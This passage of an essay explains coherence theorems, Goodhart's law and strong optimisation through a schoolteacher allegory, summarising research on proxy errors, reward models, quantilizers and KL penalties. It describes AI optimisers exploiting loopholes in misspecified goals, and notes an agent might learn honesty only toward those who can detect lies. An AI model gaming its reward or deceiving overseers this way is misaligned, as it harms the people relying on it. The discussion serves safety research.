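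An agent with a gap in its preferences can narrow the search by adopting weights, even arbitrary ones, and looking for the plan with the highest weighted sum. That plan is undominated, so the agent loses nothing by its present standards. How wise this is depends on why the gap exists. If the schoolteacher has thought about marshes and clinics for years and still has no view, she may as well set the rate between them by tossing a coin. But if she has no view because she hasn't yet thought about it, she might later regret having applied that rate to the whole valley.

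## Does coherence say anything if any behaviour fits some utility function?

When the schoolteacher drains ten hectares of marsh to open one clinic and closes another to save two hectares, we call it waste because we assume she cares about marsh and clinics. If she wanted exactly that sequence of events, she wasted nothing. We could explain any agent's behaviour this way. If we always accept that explanation, calling an agent coherent tells us nothing about how it will behave.

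### A utility function for anything

A utility function can assign 1 to the complete history of what happened and 0 to every other possible history. Whatever the agent did, it then achieved the highest utility available. Such a function fits Arbital's traveller, who spent $150 on three taxis and ended up where she started, as well as it fits a careful planner.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the objection well known in a 2018 essay now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. His version also covers what an agent would have done in situations it never met. The utility function assigns 1 point whenever the agent takes the action it would in fact take, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 for any other action. If the agent's life can end, the function must also stop assigning points permanently after the first deviation, because otherwise one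 wrong action might extend the agent's life and let it score more in total.

Shah gave the example of a robot that twitches because a random number generator controls its motors. It maximises expected utility in this sense, and nobody can exploit it, but it has no goal. Shah did expect people to build AI systems with goals. He objected to the purely mathematical argument that a superintelligent agent will obey the axioms of rationality, therefore maximise expected utility, and therefore seek survival and resources. He asked readers to imagine an AI that can predict everything with certainty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms would then require little more than transitive preferences, and hardly anyone would infer a danger to humanity from those alone.

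Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, granted that Shah's argument is technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Another commenter looked for such a connection in physical limits. An agent that received one yes-or-no signal a second could have had any of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) histories after 100 seconds. No machine could store a separate action for each, so any real machine has to ignore most differences between histories. Shah replied that the twitching robot ignores all of these differences. It is easy to build, even though the utility function it supposedly maximises would be impossible to write out.

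If the objection is right, step 3 would be true but useless. Strong optimisation would require coherent preferences, but every agent would already have them, including the schoolteacher on both Monday and Friday, so step 4 would give her no reason to change anything.

### What would count as incoherent behaviour?

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo looked for a definition of coherence that some real behaviour would fail to meet. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers an agent's preferences at a single moment between hypothetical gambles with known probabilities. Real agents act over time without knowing the probabilities, and we see only what they choose in the situations they actually face.

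If an agent's preferences can be about whole histories, anything it does can be counted as coherent. If they must instead be about *states*, meaning the world at a single moment, the traveller is incoherent, because she paid to leave Berkeley and paid again to return. But this restriction also excludes reasonable goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at one moment can't settle whether they succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Someone who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

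The restriction to states doesn't exclude much behaviour either. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything. An agent with strange enough beliefs can have a good reason for any action, and an observer can't infer its beliefs from its behaviour alone. Even the traveller doesn't return to exactly the same state, because she is older, remembers the trip and may be sunburnt. We could rule out these explanations one at a time, by saying that sunburn doesn't matter or that the beliefs are unreasonable, but we would then be relying on our own judgement, not a theorem. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor way to predict what real agents will do. He later wrote that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, although he stood by the essay's overall argument.

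A commenter suggested treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our world is likely to have goals that depend on the difference. Probably none has goals that depend on the order of a robot's random twitches, so a utility function could no longer reward one order over another. Ngo answered that this relies on facts about which goals agents have, and that coherence arguments add little once we know those facts. But they do add something in the schoolteacher's case. She knows that she cares about marsh and clinics and not about the order in which she trades them, but she still has to learn that she loses marsh by trading at two different rates.

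### What resources add

In his review of Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Wentworth asked how, if every system maximises some utility function, the essay could give so many examples of systems that don't. He answered that coherence theorems implicitly assume that an agent wants more of some resource, if only to exchange it for other things, as Robert wanted money for his hospital. We can then infer the agent's preferences about everything else from how much of the resource it will give up.

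Suppose the schoolteacher has 100 tonnes of stone, which she values only for what it can buy, and a field of pasture. She pays a contractor 40 tonnes to turn the field into a reedbed, then 25 to turn the reedbed into an orchard, and then 10 to turn the orchard back into pasture. If each payment reflects a preference about the field and the stone, her utility function must satisfy

u(pasture, 100) < u(reedbed, 60) < u(orchard, 35) < u(pasture, 25).

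But more stone is never worse for her, so u(pasture, 25) can't be higher than u(pasture, 100), and so no utility function over fields and stone fits what she did. The function that gives 1 to the actual history still fits, but only if we assume she wanted to dig and plant for their own sake.

In Wentworth's formulation, an agent fails to maximise expected utility if it could have reached the same state with strictly less of the resource in every possible world. If someone uses stone to build a flood bank and the next ten years are dry, they could have had the same valley with less stone. They weren't wasteful, though, because the bank would have saved the village in a wet year.

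Wentworth called the claim that all behaviour maximises expected utility "wildly misleading", because it is true only if outcomes or resources are defined in an uninteresting way. He expected coherence theorems to yield real predictions even about a bacterium swimming in search of food, since its energy is limited. Those predictions could be wrong, which would teach us something about the bacterium or the theorems.

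Shah replied that he had been asking a narrower question, whether one can argue for danger from AI knowing only that the system is intelligent. He accepted that the theorems are informative once we assume that there are resources, that the agent doesn't care how it uses them, and that it cares about other things those resources can affect. He said these assumptions are often easy and obvious for a particular system, but he objected to making them without saying so. He thought Yudkowsky had done this in a talk and left listeners with the impression that simple axioms imply danger.

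Wentworth also said that the excuse that any behaviour fits some utility function works less well if we know what the agent would do in other situations, and Shah agreed. Shah may have conceded too much, since his utility function already rewards the agent's action in every situation it could meet. To show that the agent is incoherent, we would need its preferences among gambles over whole histories, and only one history ever happens.

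By the end, Wentworth thought the two of them basically agreed. The theorems have content once we assume resources, but that assumption needs an argument of its own. Wentworth listed the assumption among the weaknesses of the known theorems. He thought instrumental convergence (the tendency of very different aims to require the same means) gives a strong reason to accept it for agents that have a large effect on the world. He also thought the reasoning takes some difficult steps.

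Training may provide another reason. A later commenter on Shah's essay argued that training that grades an AI system on its results will remove any preference for going round in circles. A reply pointed out that this is the kind of extra premise Shah had asked for. One has to show that the agent cares about outcomes before drawing conclusions from how well it pursues them.

The thread's argument starts from an agent with many resources, but its assumption holds only to the extent that the agent values those resources for what they can do. If the schoolteacher has her stone carried by hand because she likes to see the villagers at work, she spends more than a cart would cost but wastes nothing. The assumption is plausible for most of a galaxy's matter and energy, but less so for a valley that someone loves as it is.

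### Finding a measuring stick

A resource can also measure how much an agent prefers one thing to another. Suppose the schoolteacher would trade up to 30 tonnes of stone to turn pasture into a reedbed, and up to 10 more to turn the reedbed into an orchard. If each tonne is worth the same to her, the orchard is worth 40 tonnes more than the pasture, so she should trade up to 40 to turn the pasture directly into an orchard. If she would trade up to 60, or only up to 20, her choices are inconsistent. Wentworth calls such a resource a measuring stick of utility. His *measuring stick problem* is how to find one in an unfamiliar world, where nobody has told us what the agents use as money.

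His version requires that the agent value the resource only as a means and trade it in proportion to utility. Several commenters objected that people get less from each additional unit of almost anything. Suppose the schoolteacher's utility from stone is the natural logarithm of the amount she has, and she would give up to half her stone for the reedbed. She would give up to 50 tonnes if she had 100, and up to 500 if she had 1,000. The second amount is ten times larger, but either way she would give up at most ln 2, or about 0.69, of utility. One commenter therefore suggested requiring only that the agent can trade the resource and that more of it is never worse. That is enough to detect waste, as in the case of the field, but to measure how strong a preference is, an observer also needs to know how the value of the resource changes with the amount.

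Wentworth thinks a better theorem would derive resources from something more basic instead of assuming them. He suggests starting with an agent that makes decisions in several settings that have little effect on one another. In the schoolteacher's two villages, thousands of details matter locally, such as which roof leaks and who teaches on Tuesdays. But a decision in one village affects the other almost entirely through the stone and money left in the common store, so those are the resources. Using as little of them as she can in one village leaves her the most freedom in the other.

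Wentworth sees the same pattern in strategy games, where players constantly create and destroy buildings and armies, but only a few stocks of material matter in the long run. On this account, what counts as a resource depends on how the world works, so an observer can identify resources before knowing what the agent wants. The agent still has to care about more than one setting, because someone who cares only about the first village has no reason to leave anything in the store.

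Alex Turner, who has proved theorems about when agents seek power, reached a similar view by a different argument. Suppose an agent can go through one door to get outcome A, or through another to choose among B, C and D. There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes without ties, and in 18 of them the best outcome is behind the second door. So if we know only that the agent has a coherent ranking of these outcomes, and we think every ranking is equally likely, there is a 75% chance that it will choose the second door, which keeps more options open.

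This reasoning fails if the agent's preferences are about complete records of its own actions and observations. Suppose it presses a left or a right button twice. There are four possible records, and two begin with each button, so the 24 possible rankings are split equally between those that favour pressing left first and those that favour pressing right first. This holds even if the left button burns everything the agent owns, as long as the agent can keep pressing. Turner therefore holds that we can't infer anything about behaviour from coherence over such records, and that goal-directedness seems to arise more naturally from coherence over resources. He adds that what counts as a resource depends on where one is, since someone alone at Alpha Centauri would have no use for money but could still use more time to live.

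The 75% depends on treating all rankings as equally likely, but people who design an AI system don't choose its goals at random. The schoolteacher's case is simpler, because we know she wants things in both villages and that stone will help her get them.

### Coherence inside the agent

Another answer to the objection doesn't depend on resources. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on those an observer could read into its behaviour. Grace imagines an assistant bot that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership with morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. Nothing is wrong if the assistant enjoys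 talking to the sales bot, but if it wants only a good membership and money, and weighs them differently each time, it is incoherent by its own standards.

Grace also compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy where they are. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so neither lets the car move. Both cars behave the same way for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agree.

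This answer suits the thread's argument, because step 4 is about what the agent itself has reason to do. The schoolteacher doesn't need to infer her preferences from her behaviour, because she can ask herself whether she wanted the round trip from pasture to pasture. If she didn't, it doesn't help her that someone else might have. Shah, commenting on Grace's essay, agreed that the coherence argument works if one starts with an agent that cares about things.

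Ngo was less satisfied, pointing out that Grace never says exactly what an internal preference is, apart from a footnote that roughly describes it as something that tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That again describes behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the "health points" of a computer game character, who dies when they run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and they are related to real health, but nobody knows how many a real person has.

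Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would be a great advance if someone proved that doctors should use health points to decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that health points might help with that decision, as utilities help in economics, but not with designing an artificial liver. He thought using utility functions to design an AI system would be the same kind of mistake as using health points to design a liver. Dividing stone between villages is much more like deciding which patients to treat first, so Ngo's objection is weaker against step 3 than against a theory of how minds work.

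If coherence lies inside the agent, some odd preferences also count as coherent. Grace accepts that a creature can coherently value a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. Similarly, if the schoolteacher really cares more about marsh in one village than in the other, she should trade it at different rates in the two villages. Her Monday and Friday views conflict only if the day of the week doesn't matter to her.

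### Preferences about one's own actions

People also care about their own actions, not only the results. In a LessWrong discussion, a commenter pointed out that many people prefer not to lie, even when a lie would serve their aims and nobody would find out. Suppose the schoolteacher could get an extra £5,000 for cracked stone by saying it is sound, and she refuses. She gets what she wants, but an observer who assumed she cares only about the valley would conclude that she had wasted £5,000. The inference from coherence to efficient use of resources is therefore weaker for an agent with scruples like hers.

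This answered another commenter, who had argued that the inference fails only where preferences about immediate actions outweigh everything that follows from them. When those preferences don't decide what to do, longer-term aims do. After refusing to lie about the stone, the schoolteacher still has to choose how much to charge and what to do with the money, and she can do both well or badly. The commenter had also said that people build agents because they know more about the results they want than about how to get them. The commenter accepted the point about lying, but replied that people who always put their preferences about immediate actions first would be of little use.

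How much her scruples limit her depends on how many plans they exclude. Suppose she compares a million plans, a fifth of which involve a lie, and the honest ones are otherwise just as good on average. The best of the 800,000 honest plans represents about 19.6 bits of optimisation, compared with 19.9 for the best of the million. If her scruples excluded 999 plans in every thousand, the best remaining plan would represent about 10 bits. So an agent can optimise strongly while refusing to lie, but not if it cares how it does nearly everything.

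An absolute refusal does affect whether a single utility function can represent her. If she thinks no benefit could justify even the smallest chance of telling a lie, she violates continuity, like the person who wouldn't risk sudden death for a second candy bar. She can still choose well by first ruling out the plans in which she lies and then picking the best of the rest. The commenter who brought up lying doubted that someone like her would get any richer by working out exactly how much each scruple was worth to her.

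Scruples may even help her gain resources. The same commenter expected agents that pursue their goals without scruples to have trouble finding others to cooperate with. The other commenter agreed that there is pressure towards honesty, but warned that an agent could just as easily learn to be honest only with those who can detect dishonesty.

If the schoolteacher hires a manager, he may not share her scruples. She may tell him everything she wants for the marsh, the clinics and the school but forget to mention lying, because she has never considered lying herself. If he compares a million plans by their results alone, he will sell the cracked stone.

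## What happens when unsettled preferences are optimised strongly?

The manager would sell the cracked stone because the schoolteacher left honesty out of her instructions. An agent that has not worked out what it wants can also leave something out when it sets its own goal. The goal is only a guess, and a strong search will find the outcomes that the guess overrates. This is the argument for step 3 on the target reading. But some errors in a goal do far more harm than others, and with the mildest errors a stronger search is still better than a weaker one.

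### Errors that only disappoint

Let *G* be a plan's true value to the schoolteacher, and *M* its score on the goal she wrote down. Suppose *M* is *G* plus a random error, where *G* and the error are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Because they have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average. A plan's expected true value is therefore *M*/2, so a plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2.

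In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) imagines a research director whose trial suggests that a health programme adds four years of healthy life per $10,000. If programmes differ in quality about as much as trials err, the director should expect the programme to add two years. The table shows what this means for the schoolteacher when her manager picks the plan with the highest score.

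| Plans compared | Winner's score | Winner's expected true value | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the search grows from three plans to a million, the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value rises from 0.6 points to 3.4. But the winner's true value rises too, and stays at about 71% of that of the plan a perfect score would have picked. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this effect "regressional" and describes it as the most benign form of Goodhart's law, because the option with the highest score is still the best one to choose. It is also the hardest to avoid, since any inexact measure will diverge from the goal at the extremes, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out.

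The highest score is no longer always the best choice if some scores are less reliable than others. In Neyman's next example, half of the trials have errors three times as large, with a variance of 9 instead of 1. The director should expect the quality to be only a tenth of the score in these trials, so a score of 10 means an expected quality of 1, while a score of 4 in a more careful trial means an expected quality of 2. Yet nearly all the top scores come from the unreliable trials. An agent with unsettled preferences faces the same problem, because its guesses about what it values are more reliable on some subjects than on others. The schoolteacher has known clinics all her life but has never thought about what an opera house in the quarry would be worth to her. If she goes by her raw guesses, a strong search will favour the plans whose value to her she understands least.

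### Errors that defeat the search

Suppose instead that her score is exactly right for almost every plan, but one plan in ten thousand exploits a loophole, for example by booking every patient a hundred times, and gets between a thousand and a million undeserved points. If the manager compares ten plans, it is very unlikely that any of them exploits a loophole, and the winner's expected true value is about 1.5. With a thousand plans it is about 2.9. With ten thousand, at least one plan will probably exploit a loophole, and the expected value drops to 1.4. With a million, about a hundred plans will, and he will choose the one with the most undeserved points, which on average is no better than a plan picked at random.

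The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why the distribution of the errors matters. A high score can come from a high value, a large error, or both. In a normal distribution, extreme amounts become rare so quickly that a very high score most likely comes from a moderate amount of both. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme amounts become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, so one enormous error is more likely than a large value and a large error together.

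Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper that grew out of the post, prove this for independent values and errors. Consider all the plans that score above some bar, and keep raising the bar. If the errors have a heavy tail, and it is sufficiently heavier than the tail of the values, the expected value of these plans returns to the average for all plans. If the errors have a tail that falls off faster than any exponential, and there is no upper limit on value, the expected value rises without limit. (Both results need slightly stronger conditions on the tails than these descriptions suggest.)

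Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, which are trained on human ratings to score a language model's answers. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) looked light-tailed. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous, but its scores for text written by a language model looked light-tailed. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too. However, the researchers warn that heavy tails are common elsewhere in the world and might appear in the scores used to train later systems.

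*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines whether score and value still correlate positively among the top scorers. It calls Goodhart's law *weak* when this correlation disappears, making further optimisation useless, and *strong* when it becomes negative, making further optimisation harmful. The outcome again depends on the tails of the distributions.

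| True values | Errors | Correlation among the top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Falls to exactly zero, and the expected value levels off |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Power law | Becomes negative, and the expected value falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law | Stays high if the values have the heavier tail, and becomes negative if the errors have a much heavier one |

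Power laws are heavy-tailed distributions in which an error that is already large is likely to be much larger. Suppose the bar is 10 points and errors that exceed any given size exceed it by half that size on average. A worthless plan needs an error of 10 to clear the bar, and the worthless plans that clear it have an average error of 15, so they score 15 on average. A plan worth 1 point needs an error of only 9. Such plans have an average error of 13.5 when they clear the bar, so they score 14.5 on average, which is less than the worthless plans score.

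With errors like these, a score has to be extremely accurate before anyone can safely optimise it hard. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, for values between 0 and 1, someone whose score has a correlation of 0.9 with true value should select no more narrowly than the top 49%. A correlation of 0.99 allows them to select the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires 0.99995. By the same formula, picking one plan in a million would require a correlation within half a trillionth of 1. These limits depend on how the values are distributed. When the values, like the errors, followed a power law, the harm began only at much stronger selection.

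El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system shows. They scored 100,000 versions of the system using the user's true original taste but an underestimate of how easily it would change. The scores correlated at 0.8 with the true values, but the highest-scoring version had a true value of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

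### When errors depend on value

Most of these results assume that errors are independent of true value. Under that assumption, a strong search can't do worse on average than choosing at random. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that this is hardly a catastrophe, since it only brings people back to where they started. The reply was that the name alludes to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses its skill at an old task when it learns a new one, and that a random outcome could still be terrible if the system is powerful enough to bring about almost anything.

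Errors that depend on value can do more harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of value, but extreme errors are most common among the worst outcomes. As the search gets stronger, the expected value of the chosen outcome falls without limit.

Making a score more accurate can even make the result worse. One commenter imagined a score that is exactly right except for plans with a true value between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre plans, because errors can no longer raise the score of an excellent plan. However high a score the schoolteacher requires, she can't expect a true value of much more than 1. If the same errors had affected every plan, the expected value would have kept rising with the required score.

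Independence is also implausible for most real goals. Another commenter gave the example of measuring happiness by counting smiles on human-looking faces. The count works well in the world we know, but it fails in a world with more lifelike dummies than people. Garrabrant calls this "extremal" Goodhart, because the extreme cases lie outside the range where anyone checked the measure.

Acting on a measure can also break its connection with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who uses measurements of wind speed to place windmills and then builds so many that they slow the wind. Other people may also exploit the measure. If the schoolteacher pays her doctors for each patient they see, the doctors may send patients home half-treated so that those patients have to come back.

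### The goods that a goal leaves out

Omitting something from a goal creates errors that vary systematically with value, because a search can take resources from whatever the goal ignores. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so getting more of one attribute eventually means having less of another. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the goal is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute further and use the resources to improve one the goal includes.

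Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. None of the four amounts can fall below zero, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the amounts start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, because these are easier to measure. If the system takes equally from variety and well-being, the total first rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5, and someone who checked the results then would think the goal was a good one. After that the total falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement quality at 7.1 each and nothing left of variety or well-being.

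Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which optimisation eventually brings the person's utility below any given level, provided the missing attribute can fall far enough. The condition is roughly that gains in the other attributes cannot indefinitely make up for losses in one.

Neth criticises this condition on two grounds. First, it excludes any utility function that limits how bad things can get, although an incomplete goal can do harm even with such a limit. Second, the theorem describes what would happen if the missing attribute could fall far enough, but it may not be able to.

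In Neth's example, someone values happiness *x* and beauty *y* equally, neither can fall below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. The best outcome has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone gives about 4.25 happiness and no beauty, which is worse than a world that started with 3 of each but slightly better than one that started with 2 of each.

Neth therefore proposes two conditions that separate these cases. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best outcome has more than the minimum of at least one missing attribute. When it holds, optimising the proxy will miss the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some missing attribute is above its minimum now, and every outcome that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the present. When this condition holds, optimising the proxy will eventually leave things worse than they are now. In the example, Minimal Balance holds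 from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only when the world starts with 3 of each.

This distinction matters for an agent with many unused resources. The schoolteacher's valley already has birds and a school, so Actual Balance probably holds there, and optimising for patients alone would do harm. In a lifeless galaxy, she has little to lose. Filling it with clinics might be better than leaving it empty, even if that wastes most of its potential. The main danger with unused resources is therefore missing a much better use for them.

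Neth measures this loss as the gap in utility between the best outcome and the one the proxy leads to, which is 2.39 in the example. Working out one's true utility function is worthwhile whenever doing so uses up less utility than this gap. The gap could be very large for an agent with galaxies to settle.

One commenter found the result about missing attributes unsurprising, because the model assumes that every improvement makes something else worse. In reality, improving one thing often improves another. If the marsh filters the villagers' drinking water, a manager who cares only about their health will protect it. But he will protect it only until further protection stops helping them, and a strong search reaches that point sooner than a weak one.

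### Coherent but wrong

The bad goals in these examples are all coherent, so a coherence check would not have exposed them. Neth considers whether people could avoid proxies by keeping their preferences consistent with the axioms of expected utility. Some utility function represents any preferences that satisfy the axioms, but the axioms don't restrict which outcomes that function ranks highest. Neth points out that knowing only that an AI system obeys them does not rule out that it could kill everyone.

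On the target reading, therefore, strong optimisation requires preferences that are both coherent and *faithful*, meaning that they match what the agent wants. Coherence gives the search a ranking to optimise, but the highest-ranked outcome is good only if the ranking is faithful.

Making someone's preferences coherent can be worse than leaving them inconsistent if the new preferences don't reflect what she values. The schoolteacher loses eight hectares of marsh because her views change between Monday and Friday. Suppose she instead picks a valuation at random, and it makes one clinic bed worth a thousand pairs of bitterns. Her manager can now apply it consistently, so he drains the entire marsh. Her inconsistency wasted land, but it also prevented either goal from being pursued to an extreme.

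A defender of the original comment could reply that an agent's own preferences can't be unfaithful. If the schoolteacher comes to care only about the number of patients, she has no other goal for it to diverge from, and she can optimise it "without worrying about goodharting". That may be true after she changes, but step 4 concerns the reasons she has before, when she still cares about the birds. From her point of view then, becoming someone who would gladly drain the marsh is a way of losing it.

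### Would a sensible agent build such an optimiser?

These dangers suggest an objection to step 4. One forum commenter argued that an unchecked optimiser tends to make extreme choices that look excellent by its own exact standard and terrible by almost any other. People who work with powerful optimisers therefore keep them inside some other process. Engineers who train neural networks by gradient descent discard bad runs, gather better data and change the target when a high score turns out to mean little. A good manager wants colleagues who take small steps and check in often, and would be alarmed if they wrote down the project's goal as a formula and maximised it. People likewise put checks on their governments instead of looking for a good dictator.

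The commenter could not see how to reconcile two common beliefs: that coherent optimisers always end up doing something extreme and unwanted, and that thoughtful agents will build them, expecting them to serve their goals. Nobody would turn themselves into an expected-utility maximiser without a guarantee that it would want the right things. A capable but incoherent AI would notice the same danger and also refuse.

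Another commenter replied that this makes the question too easy, because the AI could build a separate system instead of changing itself, and could do so with guarantees. The harder question is whether it would build a coherent optimiser if it had every guarantee of alignment it wanted and unlimited time to get it right. If the first incoherent AGIs would build one, coherent optimisers still matter. They would also still be a danger to humanity, because they would be guaranteed to share the AI's aims, not ours.

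The reply saves the argument but narrows step 4. The agent has reason to build a strong optimiser only once it can be confident of the target, and until then should work towards that confidence. Assuming plenty of time is realistic unless the agent has rivals, because galaxies pass out of reach so slowly. Assuming a guarantee is more doubtful. If the agent can never get one, the objection stands, and it should keep its optimisers under supervision permanently. A third commenter suggested that the agent may need much less than a guarantee, since it is far easier to make an optimiser safe within a restricted domain than everywhere, just as a manager who can touch only the quarry doesn't need to understand the marsh.

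The example of the engineers also raises a problem for step 3. They produce highly optimised neural networks by correcting the target as they go, without settling in advance exactly what they want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a similar method can work in their model. The person keeps changing the goal so that it covers the attributes whose changes currently matter most and least to her, while the robot leaves all the others unchanged. Neth objects that she would have to measure how much every attribute matters in every situation, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

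Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", is less demanding. An agent optimises the best proxy it has, stops when things start to get worse, and looks for a better proxy. It needs to know only whether its situation is improving, though this can be hard to tell if the harm comes late or has other possible causes. It also has to be able to stop before doing permanent damage, such as using up a galaxy's stars. Training a bad network is less serious because engineers can delete it and start again.

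### Searching less hard

An agent that can't be sure of its target could optimise mildly instead. A *quantilizer* does this by ranking actions from a base distribution the agent trusts by score, then picking one at random from the top fraction *q*. Suppose the schoolteacher collects the plans that competent managers have drawn up for valleys like hers. With *q* = 1%, her manager picks one at random from the top-scoring 1%.

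Each plan in the top 1% is now 100 times as likely as it was in the collection, and every other plan has no chance at all. So no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely, and the expected cost of anything that might go wrong can't rise by more than a factor of 100 either. For any cost that is never negative,

expected cost with the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost in the base distribution.

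If one ordinary plan in 100,000 would poison the river, the quantilizer's plan has at most a one in 1,000 chance of poisoning it. This holds even if the schoolteacher never thought of the river. No such limit applies to a manager who always picks the highest-scoring plan, because that plan might be one that poisons the river.

*Another view of quantilizers* connects this to Goodhart's law. Suppose the schoolteacher knows only that her score overrates the plans in the collection by no more than one point on average. A plan that makes up a millionth of the collection could be overrated by a million points within this limit, so the highest score is almost no evidence that a plan is good. But if a quantilizer with *q* = 1% chooses the plan, the score overrates it by at most 100 points on average. A quantilizer with a suitable *q* is the best possible method for someone who wants a guarantee against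 the worst errors consistent with what she knows.

This safety comes with a weaker search. When values and errors are both normally distributed, a random plan from the top 1% has an expected true value of about 1.9, compared with 3.4 for the highest-scoring plan in a million. With the loopholes, the quantilizer does better. Only one in a hundred of the top 1% of plans exploits a loophole, so the quantilizer's choice has an expected value of about 2.6, while the highest-scoring plan in a million is worth nothing. Mild optimisation is therefore worthwhile only if the agent has reason to suspect the more dangerous kind of error.

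The limit also applies to benefits. If one ordinary plan in a billion would make the valley wonderful, the quantilizer has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of finding it. This is a serious drawback for an agent with galaxies to use, because people using ordinary methods might never find the best uses. The agent also has no collection of trustworthy plans to start from, since nobody has managed a galaxy before. Small risks also add up. If the agent makes a thousand independent choices, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

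Some ways of staying close to trusted behaviour provide less protection than others. Developers who train language models on human ratings often penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure this change with the *KL divergence*, which averages the logarithm of how much likelier each action has become. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small divergence.

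Suppose scores of at least a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ under the original behaviour, and training raises it to one in 100,000. The average score goes up by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 because the change affects so few cases. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% could not do this, because it can make an action at most 100 times as likely, and training has made these actions ten trillion times as likely.

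### Allowing for one's own mistakes

An agent might also keep searching hard but allow for its goal being wrong. Neyman's director can do this by discounting the unreliable trials and then choosing the highest result. If the schoolteacher knows that some plans exploit loopholes worth at least a thousand points, she can reject every plan that scores that high. Her manager can then compare a million plans and find one with a true value of 4.9. One forum commenter concluded that an agent can easily deal with Goodhart's law if it understands what it wants, or at least the limits of its understanding.

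Uncertainty of this kind is compatible with coherence. If the schoolteacher is torn between several utility functions, she can give each a probability and maximise the probability-weighted average, provided she can put them on a common scale. That average is itself a utility function. So she doesn't have to settle what she wants before optimising strongly, as long as her probabilities are accurate. This weakens step 3 on the target reading.

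But the schoolteacher's estimate of how far her scores mislead her can also be wrong, because it comes from ordinary plans and a strong search looks for extraordinary ones. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Something missing from all her candidate utility functions is also missing from their average, whatever probabilities she assigns. For example, if she has never considered lying, being unsure how to trade beds against birds won't make her manager honest.

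Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that averaging independent scores reduces the typical error but leaves the tail as heavy as that of the worst score, because a single enormous error still dominates the average. The median is much safer. If nine people score each plan, and each is independently fooled by a loophole one time in ten thousand, five of them have to be fooled by the same plan to raise its median score much, which happens about once in 10¹⁸ plans. But this assumes independent errors, and nine friends from the same village may all have the same blind spot.

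A more capable agent should understand itself better, and a participant in the same forum discussion thought this might make Goodhart's law less of a problem as AI systems improve. But a more capable agent also searches harder. If errors follow a power law and values lie between 0 and 1, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that errors must shrink in proportion to the share of plans the agent selects. An agent that goes from choosing the best plan in a hundred to the best in a million must make its errors ten thousand times smaller to be equally safe.

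## How could an agent with inconsistent preferences obtain coherent ones?

An agent that wants to optimise strongly needs a goal it can trust, and the agent in the 2022 thread starts without one. It could repair its own preferences, or its conflicting parts could agree on a compromise. The original commenter thought the agent was more likely to build a separate agent that is coherent from the start.

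### Repairing a cycle

Suppose the schoolteacher prefers the marsh to the clinic, the clinic to the school, and the school to the marsh. These preferences have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, measured by how many tonnes of stone she would give up to get the option she prefers. *Learning to Order Things* (2011) points out that a ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. She therefore has to reverse at least one, and reversing the weakest changes her preferences least. She then ranks the marsh first, the clinic second and the school last. Each of the other five rankings would reverse preferences with a total strength of between 4 and 9.

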